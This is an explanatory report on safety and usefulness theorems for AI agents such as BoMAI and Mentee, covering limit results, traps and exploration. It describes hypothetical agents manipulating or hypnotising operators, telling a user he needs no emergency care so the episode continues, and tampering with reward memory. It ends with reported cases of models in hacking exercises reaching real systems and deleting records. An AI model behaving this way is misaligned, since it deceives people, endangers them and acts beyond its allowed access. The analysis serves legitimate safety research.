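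The comparison makes sense because an accurate model of the room has to include the operator. Each evaluation therefore costs at least as much as simulating a person for an episode, and the same budget would pay for one simulated person per evaluation. The numbers are absurd. In an episode with ten messages of 100 characters, drawn from an alphabet of 30, the agent has about 10^1,477 possible sequences to consider, even before it allows for the operator's replies. (People would be very slow at running a world-model by hand, but even a slowdown of 10^30 hardly matters at that scale.)

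Cohen said that he obviously hadn't solved the problem of tractable general intelligence, and that the question was whether the framework could be competitive. A practical version would replace the brute-force search with Monte Carlo tree search, which samples promising plans instead of checking all of them, or with something better. He thought the agent's potential was quite high because it was basically an ordinary reinforcement learner with an unusual prior. He added that someone would have to check whether each approximation broke the safety result, most plausibly by letting in "optimization daemons", subprograms with goals of their own, but he was content to leave that for later.

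Christiano was sympathetic but would have preferred to state an explicit assumption about what the planner can do, and then show how to use any planner that meets it. This is easy to do for usefulness. Suppose the planner always finds a plan whose predicted reward is at most g below the mentor's. By the same argument as before, the plan's true reward is at most g + 2e below the mentor's. If an episode's maximum reward is 10, g is 0.5 and e is 0.1, the agent gets at most 0.7 less than the mentor, and the planner doesn't have to search every plan.

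Safety is harder because the safety proof covers only the agent's world-model. That is enough for an exact planner, which acts only on reasons found in that model. But a learned planner might have picked up other tendencies in training, and a benign world-model wouldn't remove them. Approximate search for the most probable world-model is also a problem, because it may never find the true one, and the accuracy result depends on finding it.

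Cohen and colleagues compare their agent to minimax, the exhaustive method for finding the best move in a game, and say that nobody could have conceived of the game-playing program AlphaZero without minimax. This is a fair defense of theory, but AlphaZero is useful without the guarantee of perfect play that full minimax search provides. Giving up the guarantee is fine for a board game but would defeat the purpose of Cohen and colleagues' agent.

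### Answers that only look good

Even with unlimited computation, the agent maximizes the reward that the operator enters, and the operator can reward only what seems right before the door opens. Christiano called this the main problem with the agent's competitiveness. He wrote that he would "quickly be left behind" if he relied on such a system in a complicated world full of people with less restricted AI advisers.

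Wei Dai had made the same point with an example. Suppose the operator describes symptoms and asks whether he needs emergency treatment. Even if the true answer is yes, the agent will say no, because leaving for the hospital would end the episode and the agent's reward. Another participant argued that the agent would never solve a problem harder than manipulating its operator. Dai thought there was a more than 90% chance that hypnosis or similar persuasion would be the best strategy if the episodes and answers were long enough. Shortening them would make the agent safer but would also limit the work it could do.

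The usefulness theorem can't settle this, because it measures the agent and the mentor by the reward the operator enters. "Human-level" could mean that the agent is as good as the mentor at cancer research, or only at impressing the operator.

Cohen expected manipulation to be harder than most useful tasks. His main reply, though, was that a bad answer from an unambitious agent is not a catastrophe, so people can adjust the setup until it works. A cancer researcher could test the agent's proposal outside and, if it failed, ask again with what they had learned. The researcher could also use the next episode to ask why a new proposal would fail. Dai objected that the agent would choose that criticism for its persuasiveness too, so the researcher would need a criticism of the criticism, and so on. If every argument has three possible replies and the exchange goes ten levels deep, there are 59,049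 final positions, and checking them all in one-hour episodes would take almost seven years. Cohen agreed that the search was still exponential, but he hoped operators would get better at spotting bad reasoning, until correct reasoning became the agent's easiest way to convince them.

Dai also thought repeated adjustment could be dangerous, because each time people blocked one form of manipulation and tried again, the agent would get another chance to find a catastrophic one. Cohen disagreed, arguing that the agent would have no incentive to cause harm outside the room. They did not resolve the disagreement.

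In their 2021 paper, Cohen and colleagues sketch two variants that aim for correct answers. One puts two agents in the room to argue opposite sides of a question, and both lose if the door opens early. The other replaces reward with a test of the operator's understanding. At the end of an episode, the operator reads a description of a possible event and enters his probability for it. The agent tries to maximize the expected logarithm of the probability the operator gave to what actually happens. If the event occurs, the agent scores −0.11 if the operator gave it 90%, −0.69 if he gave it 50%, and −2.30 if he gave it 10%. The agent treats the record of real events as beyond its influence, so it has no reason to rig the record.

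This variant gets closer to usefulness, but it needs events whose outcomes people can check, and the choice of events matters. Cohen noted in the thread that with an obvious scoring rule, an agent asked about possible drugs might just advise the operator to predict that none of them will work. An agent asked about cancer might teach the operator economics if that improved his predictions more. Neither variant has its own usefulness theorem.

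### A table for both claims

Anyone with a safety proof can set out the safety and usefulness claims in a table like the one below, which is filled in for BoMAI. The author should give a number or formula for each quantity if the proof has one, and otherwise say whether the quantity goes to infinity or is unlimited from the start. A buyer can then add a column with their deadline, their budget and the rival system they would otherwise use.

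| Quantity | What to write down | BoMAI's safety theorem | BoMAI's usefulness theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Length and number of episodes before the claim holds | Fixed length; number goes to infinity | Fixed length; number goes to infinity |
| Data | What the agent observes, and how much of it | Goes to infinity with the episodes | Goes to infinity with the episodes, including some led by the mentor |
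| Computing power | Cost of training and of each decision | Unlimited from the start | Unlimited from the start |
| Human help | Hours of work by mentors, operators and evaluators | Operator in every episode, unless a machine can score the task; mentor's chance of taking over goes to zero | The same |
| Comparator | Who or what would otherwise do the job, and how to score both | None; the theorem concerns the agent's own incentives | A human mentor, scored by the reward entered |
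| Other settings | Any parameter that the proof sends to a limit | β in the memory penalty goes to zero | None; any fixed β will do |

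## What a limit says about finite times

The results for BoMAI establish safety and human-level reward only in the limit, as the number of episodes goes to infinity. Other convergence theorems give more information about finite times, and a few come with a proof that no useful bound on the time to converge exists. A simple thought experiment shows whether a theorem gives any information about finite times.

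### Replacing the first trillion steps

Suppose a theorem shows that, with probability 1, an agent eventually stops taking dangerous actions. A second agent could act arbitrarily for its first trillion steps and then hand over to the first agent, which treats those steps as part of its history. If the theorem holds for any starting history, and the trillion steps do no lasting damage, the second agent also eventually stops. The theorem is true of both agents, so a buyer can't use it to tell them apart.

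The condition on the starting history is mild for a Bayesian agent. A finite run of observations can't reduce the true model's probability to zero, because those observations have a positive probability under the true model. The agent then starts from new weights, and the convergence proof still applies. Cohen and colleagues prove both halves of their safety argument for every policy that could choose the agent's actions. BoMAI's most probable model would therefore still become benign, with the same probability, if something else had controlled the first trillion episodes, as long as it left the computer and the room intact.

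A theorem with an explicit number does constrain finite times. If it allows at most 1,000 dangerous actions on average, an agent that takes a trillion dangerous actions violates it. An author can therefore test a theorem by replacing the first N steps with the worst behavior imaginable and checking whether this contradicts the theorem. If no value of N produces a contradiction, the theorem is a pure limit.

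Nobody would build the second agent on purpose, and a limit may still be a good guide to the early behavior of a natural algorithm. But both agents have the same limit, so whether it is a good guide depends on the algorithm and on how the proof works.

### A bounded total with unknown timing

Some of the most informative results are about Bayesian prediction. A *Bayesian mixture* predicts by averaging the predictions of all its models, weighted by their current probabilities. Its squared error in one round is the sum, over all possible observations, of the squared difference between the mixture's probability and the true probability. Ray Solomonoff proved that the expected total of these errors over infinitely many rounds is at most ln(1/w), where w is the prior weight of the true model. *Asymptotics of Discrete MDL for Online Prediction* (Poland and Hutter, 2005) uses this theorem as its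 benchmark.

The mixture contains the truth with weight w, so it gives any sequence of observations at least w times the probability that the truth gives it. The logarithm of the ratio of the truth's probability to the mixture's is therefore at most ln(1/w). This logarithm is the sum of the log ratios for the individual rounds, and in each round the expected log ratio is at least as large as the squared error. So the expected sum of the squared errors is at most ln(1/w).

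If the truth takes 1,000 bits to specify, w is 2^-1000 and ln(1/w) is 693 nats. Each round in which the mixture is off by more than 0.1 uses up at least 0.01 nats of this total, so the expected number of such rounds is at most 69,315. The chance of more than 6.9 million such rounds is at most about 1%. An agent that spent its first trillion rounds making errors of this size would violate the theorem, so the theorem passes the test.

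A bound on total squared error doesn't show when the errors happen. Suppose a mixture contains two models, one that predicts a 1 in every round and one that predicts a 1 for a billion rounds and a 0 from then on. The second model is true and has a prior weight of 1%. The mixture predicts perfectly for a billion rounds, with no sign of the coming error, and then gives a 99% probability to the wrong observation. The squared error in that round is 1.96, well within the bound of ln(100) ≈ 4.6.

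A developer can limit the chance that a single round is bad by picking the round at random. The expected number of bad rounds among the first 10 million is at most 69,315, so a round picked at random from them is bad with a probability of at most 0.7%. But this gives no guarantee for round 10,000,001, when deployment might begin. The bound on the expected number of bad rounds is most useful when the damage in each round has a known maximum, because it then limits the expected total damage from bad predictions, whenever they happen.

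BoMAI plans with its single most probable model instead of a mixture. For predictors of this kind, Poland and Hutter prove that the same total is at most 21/w, which is exponentially larger than ln(1/w).

| Prior weight of the truth, w | Total squared error, mixture | Total squared error, single model | Expected rounds off by more than 0.1, mixture | Expected rounds off by more than 0.1, single model |
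|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-10 | 6.9 | 21,504 | 693 | 2.2 million |
| 2^-100 | 69 | 2.7 × 10^31 | 6,931 | 2.7 × 10^33 |
| 2^-1000 | 693 | 2.3 × 10^302 | 69,315 | 2.3 × 10^304 |

These are all upper bounds, and a single-model predictor may do far better. But Poland and Hutter show that the 1/w bound can't be improved in general by more than a constant factor. In one of their examples, N models have equal prior weight. The true model always predicts 1. Each of the other N − 1 models predicts 1 before its switching round and 0 from that round on, with one model switching in each round from 1 to N − 1.

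In the worst case for tie-breaking, a single-model predictor always follows the rival that is due to switch in the current round. It predicts a 0, observes a 1, discards that rival and moves on to the next. With N = 1,000, it can be wrong 999 times in a row. Poland and Hutter work this out for a more cautious variant, which stays at 50% for all 999 rounds. The mixture's squared errors add up to less than 1.3, because only one of the remaining models predicts a 0 in any given round.

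Their other example also has a total error proportional to 1/w, but the error in each round soon becomes small. The truth is a fair coin, and the rivals are coins that come up heads 75% of the time, 62.5%, 56.25% and so on toward 50%. After n tosses, only rivals within roughly 1/√n of a half are still plausible, so the squared error is only about 1/n. Errors of this size can add up to a large total, but only over an enormous number of rounds. Poland and Hutter call the behavior in the first example critical and the behavior in this one tolerable in practice, although the bound on the total is much the same for both.

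*Strong Asymptotic Assertions for Discrete MDL in Regression and Classification* concludes that people who use a single-model predictor have to choose its models and prior carefully. A mixture learns quickly even with an unfavorable set of models, but it takes more computation. In many cases computing it is infeasible, according to *MDL Convergence Speed for Bernoulli Sequences*. BoMAI's safety proof relies on following one model at a time, but the mixture has by far the better guarantee of learning quickly.

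Both bounds also depend on w, the prior weight of the truth, which nobody knows because the truth itself is unknown. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) face the same problem in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, where the agent's main setting should be well below such a weight, and they accept that someone will have to estimate it. A bad estimate affects the mixture's bound much less than the single-model bound. If the truth takes 100 more bits to specify than expected, the mixture's bound on total error rises by 69, while the single-model bound becomes 10^30 times as large.

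### Rates that depend on the problem

In classification theory, convergence can come with even less information about finite times. A classifier learns from labeled examples, such as emails marked as spam or not, and then labels new ones. Some learning rules are *universally consistent*, which means that their error rate approaches the lowest achievable as the number of examples grows, whatever the source of the examples.

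Devroye (1982) proved in *Any Discrimination Rule Can Have an Arbitrarily Bad Probability of Error* that this guarantee can't include a rate of convergence that holds for every source of examples. For any learning rule and any sequence of positive numbers that shrinks to zero, however slowly, some source of examples makes the rule's error exceed the best achievable error by more than the nth number for infinitely many sample sizes n. If the sequence is 1/log10(n) and a trillion is one of these sample sizes, the rule's error is still more than 8 percentage points above the best achievable error after a trillion examples.

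In Devroye's theorem, one fixed source is bad at all these sample sizes. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) contrast this with worst-case bounds, where the bad source can differ for each n. As Antos and Lugosi explain, worst-case bounds therefore don't describe how the error falls on any single problem as the examples accumulate. That decrease matters to a developer, who faces one fixed problem without knowing which one it is.

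Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Universal Learning*, worked out how fast the error can fall on a single problem, assuming that some function in a known set fits the examples almost perfectly. Apart from trivial cases, only three speeds are possible:

- Exponential, as for any finite set of at least three functions.
- Proportional to 1/n, as when the learner has to find a threshold on a line.
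- Arbitrarily slow, as when the set contains every function that satisfies a mild technical condition.

Even when error falls exponentially, we may not know when it will be small, because the constants in the rate can depend on the unknown problem. Suppose the error on problem k stays at 50% for the first k examples and then halves with each further one. The error falls exponentially on every problem, but after a million examples it is still 50% on problem 1,000,000 and all later ones. If we don't know k, no sample size guarantees an error below 50%. Bousquet and colleagues show that some real learning problems are like this, with an exponential rate on each source of examples but no worst-case guarantee across all sources.

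A finite set of functions shows where the constant comes from. With 1,000 candidates, the chance that at least one function with an error rate of e or more fits all n examples is at most 1,000 × (1 − e)^n. If every wrong function errs at least 10% of the time, 110 examples bring this chance below 1%. If some functions err only once in a million cases, guaranteeing the same chance this way takes about 11.5 million examples. A function that errs so rarely does little harm on average, unless its rare errors are dangerous.

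In this framework, every set of functions is learnable in the limit. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022), which extends the three speeds to problems with more than two labels, treats arbitrarily slow learning as the counterpart of not being learnable in the worst-case theory. A proof of convergence alone therefore doesn't distinguish easy problems from those that can only be learned arbitrarily slowly. The Bayesian bounds also depend on the unknown truth, but only through w, so an author can calculate a value for them from a pessimistic guess for w.

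### A deadline that no program can compute

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day while a slower process generates proofs. The paper treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the statement is true. The algorithm must set prices so that no trader with a reasonably fast strategy and a limit on possible losses can make unlimited profits. Many attractive properties follow from this condition. For example, the probability of a provable statement converges to 1, and the probability of an unprovable one converges to a value below 1.

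But no program can compute, in general, how long convergence takes. Garrabrant and colleagues derive this from the *halting problem*, the task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. We can see the connection by supposing that some method could take any statement and any margin, and return a day after which the statement's probability stays within that margin of its final value.

To find out whether a program halts, one could then run it while computing the final probability of "this program halts" more and more precisely. If the program halts, the run will end. If it never halts, a sound system cannot prove that it does, so the final probability is below 1, and the estimate will eventually be precise enough to confirm this. This method would solve the halting problem, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do so.

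This negative result is stronger than Devroye's in one respect. His arises because nobody knows the source of the examples, but here there is no general way to calculate the deadline even though everyone can read the statement and the algorithm.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove the changed-prefix argument for logical induction. Their algorithm still meets the condition if one changes its probabilities on any finite number of days. On day 17, for instance, it might give "A and B" a probability of 12% and B alone a probability of 1%. It will eventually correct such mistakes, but the condition doesn't require it to do so by any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical".

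### Whether the reason for the limit applies earlier

Even when a theorem implies nothing about finite times, its proof can be informative. Cohen and colleagues appeal to this in their conclusion, writing that eventual unambitiousness with high probability "doesn't happen by accident" and suggests that everything is "conspiring" to make the agent unambitious for its entire lifetime. They repeated the passage almost unchanged in 2021, without adding a finite-time bound.

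This inference fails in general. An eventually safe agent is still eventually safe if someone replaces its first trillion steps, but nothing has to favor safety during those steps. The first version of BoMAI is a less artificial counterexample, because precomputed tables could evade its penalty for an astronomical number of episodes. The strength of the inference depends on the particular mechanism in the proof and when that mechanism starts to work.

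Cohen and colleagues' more specific argument doesn't depend on this inference. They argue that the agent will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, and that people could easily teach it this during mentor-led episodes. Such training would be evidence against crude models in which leaving the room is rewarded, but not against the stored-number model, which also predicts no further reward after an early exit unless somebody later overwrites the memory.

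In the *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* thread, Christiano questioned whether the mechanism was necessary. He thought asymptotic safety was easier to prove than Cohen made it sound, provided "nothing goes irreversibly wrong at any finite time". Whenever the agent's most probable model and the intended model make different predictions, the former loses probability relative to the latter. This can happen only finitely often, so the agent behaves as intended after the last such disagreement. The proof would then need no special prior against dangerous models.

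Cohen objected that experience tests only predictions about actions the agent actually takes, so the stored-number model need not lose any probability while the memory stays intact. Christiano replied that the difference doesn't matter until the agent acts on it. Once the agent tries to tamper, the two models predict different rewards for an action it has taken, and the wrong model loses probability. The agent can therefore act on the incentive only finitely often. Cohen acknowledged the point, and said he had limited himself to a design whose eventual safety didn't depend on dangerous behavior along the way.

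Christiano's argument shows that a limit alone rules out little, since an agent that tries to seize its reward a thousand times and then gives up still satisfies the limit. The argument also depends heavily on the attempts failing. If one succeeded, the computer's memory would contain maximum rewards, as the stored-number model predicted, and that model would gain probability instead of losing it.

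Christiano's argument also proves something different from the published theorem. Its conclusion is that the agent stops *acting* on a dangerous incentive, whereas the theorem's is that the agent's model eventually contains no such incentive, even for plans the agent has never tried. Good predictions alone can't establish that, because they don't always identify the true model. Poland and Hutter give an example in which the true model predicts only 0s and has a prior weight of 1/8. Suppose a second model has the other 7/8 and predicts a 1 with probability 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. In the limit of an endless run of 0s, the second model is still about twice as probable as the true one, even though its predictions have become almost perfect.

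Christiano was still not convinced. He wrote that Cohen was aiming at something stronger than the theorem established, and that many things similar to the memory problem could also cause trouble. He thought the theorem avoided these only through the same "unsatisfying asymptotic feature" that would have solved the memory problem anyway. Cohen took this feature to be trial and error with unsafe policies, and denied that his proof relied on it. He said each part of the proof could be seen as making predictions come out right "without ever being tested".

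The published proof supports each of them in part. As Cohen describes, the memory penalty lowers the probability of memory-heavy models before anyone has tested them. That protection can start with the first episode, so it applies at finite times too, which isn't clear from the name "asymptotically unambitious". But the Space Requirements Assumption covers only accurate models, and models become accurate through ordinary trial and error. Until then, the agent may plan with a model that uses little memory, makes mistakes and isn't benign.

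Cohen considered having the mentor cover this period by controlling the first E episodes. In the draft's version of the proof, the agent is safe from the later of two dates. One is when the prior has eliminated the simple stored-number models, and E can be set larger than that. The other is when the agent's model becomes accurate about the agent's own behavior, which gets later as E grows because the agent can't test predictions about its own policy while the mentor is acting. A long enough period under the mentor would therefore make the agent benign when it first took control, but an uncertain period would follow.

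He had two reasons not to worry much about that period. First, the agent would be dangerous only if it were confused, like a self-driving car that misreads the road. Second, he couldn't think of a dangerous model that was likely to rank first at that stage, though he gave this little weight after overlooking the stored-number model for so long.

The comparison with a car is too reassuring. A model can fail the theorem's strict standard of accuracy just by misjudging how often the operator makes typing mistakes, and still be excellent at predicting what persuades him. The period is also not guaranteed to be short, because the single-model bound allows an enormous number of bad rounds and covers only errors in individual rounds, not accuracy about the whole future.

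Other proofs can be examined in the same way, by writing next to each lemma the time from which it holds. For BoMAI, only the accuracy result has no stated time. Until that result holds, the agent is learning from its mistakes, which is acceptable only if none of them is irreversible, a condition Christiano attached to his argument.

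## Errors that cannot be undone

Some standard definitions of success ignore *traps*, states from which an agent can never recover the value it has lost. A theorem that uses such a definition can depend on Christiano's condition, that nothing goes irreversibly wrong, without listing it as an assumption. Anyone using a limit result therefore has to check how its definition of success treats an agent in a trap.

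### How an agent in a trap can count as optimal

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two standards for an agent that has to learn what environment it is in. Both use the agent's *value*, its expected future reward, with later rewards counting for less, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The gap at each step is the difference between the highest value any policy could achieve from that point on and the agent's value. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* for a class of environments if this gap goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is *weakly asymptotically optimal* if the average gap over all steps so far goes to zero in every environment in the class. A weakly optimal agent can make serious mistakes forever, as long as the share of its time they take up goes to zero.

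Both standards compare the agent with the best policy "from that point on", so they don't count what it lost through an earlier error that cannot be undone. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 per step until it presses a button at step 10 that ends all reward. From step 11, even the best possible policy gets nothing, so the gap stays at zero and the agent meets both standards. Measured against a policy that never pressed the button, its regret after 1,000 steps would be 990.

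Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that an agent that ended up in an inescapable "hell" would count as optimal, and they saw no way around this for learning agents in environments with traps. Leike, Lattimore and colleagues (2016), in *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments*, add that an asymptotically optimal agent has to explore all the traps, because any of them might contain hidden treasure.

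*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) explains that many bounds for agents that learn in episodes are just as forgiving. Some assume that the world resets after each episode. Others compare the agent with a policy that acts optimally in the current episode but starts from the state that the agent's earlier actions produced. If the agent ruins its prospects in episode 3, these bounds then count only the reward lost in that episode.

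BoMAI's usefulness theorem has this second form because it compares the agent with a mentor in the same position. If an early episode left the operator permanently confused, the theorem would still hold, because the mentor would face the same confused operator. The safety theorem is no stricter about what happened earlier.

An author can check a theorem by adding to the environment a button that ends all future reward and supposing that the agent presses it. If the theorem's conclusion still holds, the theorem does not protect against traps.

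### Heaven or Hell

The obvious repair, comparing the agent with a policy that acts well from the beginning, sets a standard that no agent can meet in every environment. Hutter (2000) gives a simple example in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. In one environment, a first action of 0 brings a reward of 1 at every later step, and a first action of 1 brings no reward ever. In the other environment, the effects are swapped. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) call this the "Heaven or Hell" problem in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*.

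An agent that picks action 0 with probability p has an expected loss over T steps of (1 − p)T in the first environment and pT in the second, so its expected loss is at least T/2 in one of them. More time doesn't help, because the agent has to choose before it has learned anything.

Any useful guarantee therefore needs a further assumption. Plaut and colleagues sort these assumptions into three groups: every error is recoverable, the agent knows enough in advance to avoid disaster, or somebody helps the agent. The first is the most common. One version is *ergodicity*, which means the agent can always get from any state to any other.

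Leike and colleagues use a related condition called recoverability. Suppose one agent follows the worst possible policy for t steps and then switches to the best one, while another follows the best policy throughout. For large t, the first agent's prospects must be almost as good as the second's. They prove that their agent's average regret goes to zero under this condition and some mild conditions on how the agent discounts later rewards.

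This assumption may be reasonable for a video game. Kosoy gives spacecraft, surgery and rescue work as examples where it fails, at least when a simulation can't match the real task closely enough to train the agent in simulation first.

### Three agents that explore everything

Researchers have designed several agents that approach optimal value in every environment a computer could simulate. The agents differ in how they explore.

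The Thompson sampling agent of Leike and colleagues draws one world-model at random, according to the current probabilities, acts for one *effective horizon* as if that model were true, and then draws again. The effective horizon is the number of steps that carry almost all the weight in the agent's value. If each step counts 1% less than the one before, 459 steps carry 99% of the weight. If a policy looks better under a false model, the agent will sooner or later try it and find out that it doesn't work.

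A second agent, BayesExp, described in Leike's thesis *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), estimates how much it could learn within its horizon. If the expected information exceeds a threshold, the agent spends a whole effective horizon gathering information. Otherwise it takes one step toward reward and checks again. The threshold falls toward zero over time, so the agent becomes willing to explore for ever smaller amounts of information.

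The third agent is Inq (Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner), from Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*. Inq considers "expeditions" of every length m, each planned to learn as much as possible about its environment. Its chance of taking the next step of an expedition is proportional to the information it expects to gain, up to a maximum of 1/(m²(m + 1)). For a ten-step expedition, the maximum is 1 in 1,100. Inq decides again at every step, so its chance of completing a given ten-step expedition is less than 1 in 10^30, unless it has other reasons to take the same actions. It will still complete such expeditions eventually if there is enough to learn from them.

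Inq is strongly asymptotically optimal if its horizon stays bounded, and BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal under a milder condition. For Thompson sampling, Leike and colleagues proved that the *expected* gap between the agent's value and the optimal value goes to zero, but they gave no rate and left open whether the agent is weakly asymptotically optimal.

### Why exploring everything ends in disaster

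In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study such exploration in a dangerous world. They prove that if an agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, and its value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1 (the No Heaven assumption), then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible.

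An event stays accessible if some recognizable situation keeps recurring and some fixed routine, started in that situation, causes the event with at least a fixed chance ε. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem is a little weaker and covers only situations that recur in a positive share of all steps.

The title comes from applying the theorem to the event "the agent gets destroyed". Either the agent gets destroyed, or it loses any recognizable opportunity to bring that about, which the paper calls incapacitation. The word suits an advanced agent in the real world, which would have to lose a great deal of its power before it could no longer destroy itself. The paper acknowledges that the word doesn't fit a chess program, which never had that power. An agent in a harmless environment is also "incapacitated" without losing anything.

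The theorem covers every event, so it also applies to harm to other people. If the agent keeps the ability to cause a particular disaster, it will eventually do so.

The proof rests on the paper's Try Everything Lemma. Suppose the agent performs some routine in a recurring situation only three times, and suppose a second environment is identical to the true one until the fourth performance, after which it gives maximum reward forever. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so it has the same experience and behaves the same way in both environments. In the second environment, maximum reward is always available, but by No Heaven the agent keeps getting less. The gap between what it gets and what it could get never closes, which contradicts strong optimality. The same argument rules out any other finite number, so the agent performs the routine infinitely often.

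If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving is at most 37% over 1,000 attempts, at most 0.005% over 10,000, and zero over infinitely many.

One author wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. It bothered him that he might be missing out, but he never tried it. An asymptotically optimal agent in his position would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

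A *Bayes-optimal* agent explores only when its current beliefs make this worthwhile, so it can stop exploring. In one of the paper's examples, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent initially assigns a 50% probability to that step never coming. Each step counts 10% less than the one before. At the start, trying action 1 once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that action 1 will never give a reward rises to 102/103. Trying it once more then has an expected value of at most 0.455, so the agent chooses action 0.

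In an online discussion of *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, someone asked why the paper didn't simply conclude that we should use Bayes-optimal agents. Cohen replied that almost any policy is Bayes-optimal for some prior. Bayes-optimality alone therefore doesn't determine how much an agent will risk to learn.

### How long the agent survives

The destruction theorem is itself a limit result and does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t, and 1% of its exploratory actions are fatal. If it has survived so far, its chance of dying at step t is 0.01/t. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without bound, so the agent would explore infinitely often if it never died, and its chance of surviving forever is zero.

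But that sum grows very slowly. The agent has an 87% chance of surviving a million steps, and that chance falls to 50% only after about 7 × 10^29 steps. At a billion steps per second, that many steps would take more than a thousand times the age of the universe.

If the fatal chance is 0.01/t² instead, the risks across all steps add up to less than 0.017, so the agent has a more than 98% chance of surviving forever. The table also includes a third agent, whose fatal chance is 0.5/t².

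| Steps | Survival if fatal chance is 0.01/t | If 0.01/t² | If 0.5/t² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 50.0% |
| 1,000 | 92.8% | 98.4% | 35.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 86.6% | 98.4% | 35.8% |
| 10^12 | 75.4% | 98.4% | 35.8% |
| Forever | 0 | 98.4% | 35.8% |

Someone who looked only at the last row would prefer an agent whose chance of a fatal error at step t is 0.5/t² to one whose chance is 0.01/t. Yet the agent with 0.01/t is more likely to survive any run shorter than about 10^44 steps. Proofs that an agent is safe or doomed in the limit can therefore matter little to a buyer.

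A designer can't always choose the faster schedule, because an agent that explores with probability 1/t² will, with probability 1, eventually stop exploring, so it is no longer guaranteed to be optimal in every environment. Still, more than half of the risk over a million steps at 0.01/t falls within the first thousand, so a designer could remove much of it by making early exploration safer.

### Leaving exploration to a mentor

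The 2020 paper proposes an agent called Mentee, which explores only by letting a mentor act for it. Like BoMAI, it lets the mentor act more often when it expects to learn more, but it plans beyond a single episode, so it considers mentor-led periods of many different lengths. The mentor doesn't have to be an expert.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter prove that if Mentee's horizon stays bounded, then with probability 1 its chance of deferring to the mentor goes to zero and its value in the limit is at least the mentor's. Mentee isn't guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal, so it doesn't have to try every dangerous routine.

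But Mentee's guarantee also fails the button test, because it compares the agent and the mentor from the same position. If Mentee falls into a trap, a mentor who takes over there can do no better. Mentee could fall into one while acting on its own if it generalizes badly from what it has seen. The paper acknowledges this and claims safety only for the agent's exploration. Kosoy and Plaut and colleagues prove stronger results for agents that ask for help, and those results count falling into a trap as a loss.

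The paper also tests Mentee on a 10 × 10 grid. Some cells have a 75% chance of giving a reward of 1 at each visit. Each cell has a 20% chance of being a trap, which gives a reward of −30 at every step forever. The mentor knows where the traps are and avoids them, but otherwise moves at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than Inq, BayesExp, the Thompson sampling agent and the mentor itself. Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps, while the three other agents explored until they fell into traps.

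The experiment shows, unsurprisingly, that access to someone who knows the traps is valuable. To show that Mentee's rule for when to ask is also good, it would need to compare Mentee with agents that have the same mentor but ask by a different rule, such as asking at random. Outperforming a mentor who moves at random is also weak evidence that Mentee is useful.

### Whether an agent can be safe for its whole lifetime

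In the post *Value Learning is only Asymptotically Safe*, Cohen asked whether we can aim for anything stronger than asymptotic safety. He imagined an agent that correctly learns from its observations what people would want on reflection. Some sequence of observations would presumably convince it that everyone is better off dead. Cosmic rays can flip bits in a computer's memory, so there is a tiny but nonzero chance that they will produce exactly that sequence. Therefore, no such agent is safe for its whole lifetime with probability 1.

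Cohen didn't consider cosmic rays a serious danger and called them a risk he was willing to take. He thought the agent would presumably still be asymptotically safe, because it could learn how often bits flip and allow for this.

This seems to depend on how the risk changes over time. If the chance of a fatal pattern stayed at one in a trillion per year, the pattern would eventually occur with probability 1. If the chance halved every year, the total over all time would be at most two in a trillion. One person who replied to the post suggested that the risk might decline because an agent with more data would probably need more false data to change its mind. If the agent runs for only a century, though, the risk is at most one in ten billion in either case.

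Another reply objected to the title and suggested aiming for a bound under which, by a stated time T, the agent is within ε of optimal with probability at least 1 − δ. This is a better target than certainty or a bare limit, because a developer can compare δ with other risks. But the bound should also cover what happens before T. An agent that is almost certain to be near-optimal after a million steps may already have done irreversible damage, and if near-optimal means the best it can do from its current position, that damage won't count against it.

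Participants also disagreed about how common irreversible errors are. One thought that most actions that look reasonable in the real world have no important irreversible consequences, so a theorem that assumes recoverable errors would hold approximately. That may be true, but an agent that explores widely will also try actions that don't look reasonable.

### Tests that were not isolated

Developers can tolerate dangerous mistakes during training and testing if the mistakes stay inside a closed environment. BoMAI's proof assumes that its sealed room contains them.

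*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which an assumption of this kind was wrong. Anthropic was running its Claude models on hacking exercises built by an outside partner. The models were instructed that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. The models gained unauthorized access to real outside systems, and in one case the model deleted records there.

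Anthropic at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had mistaken real targets for simulated ones. After a closer look, it concluded that the models had also dismissed evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. One model stopped once it recognized that its target was real, but when researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the same exercise, it usually continued the attack.

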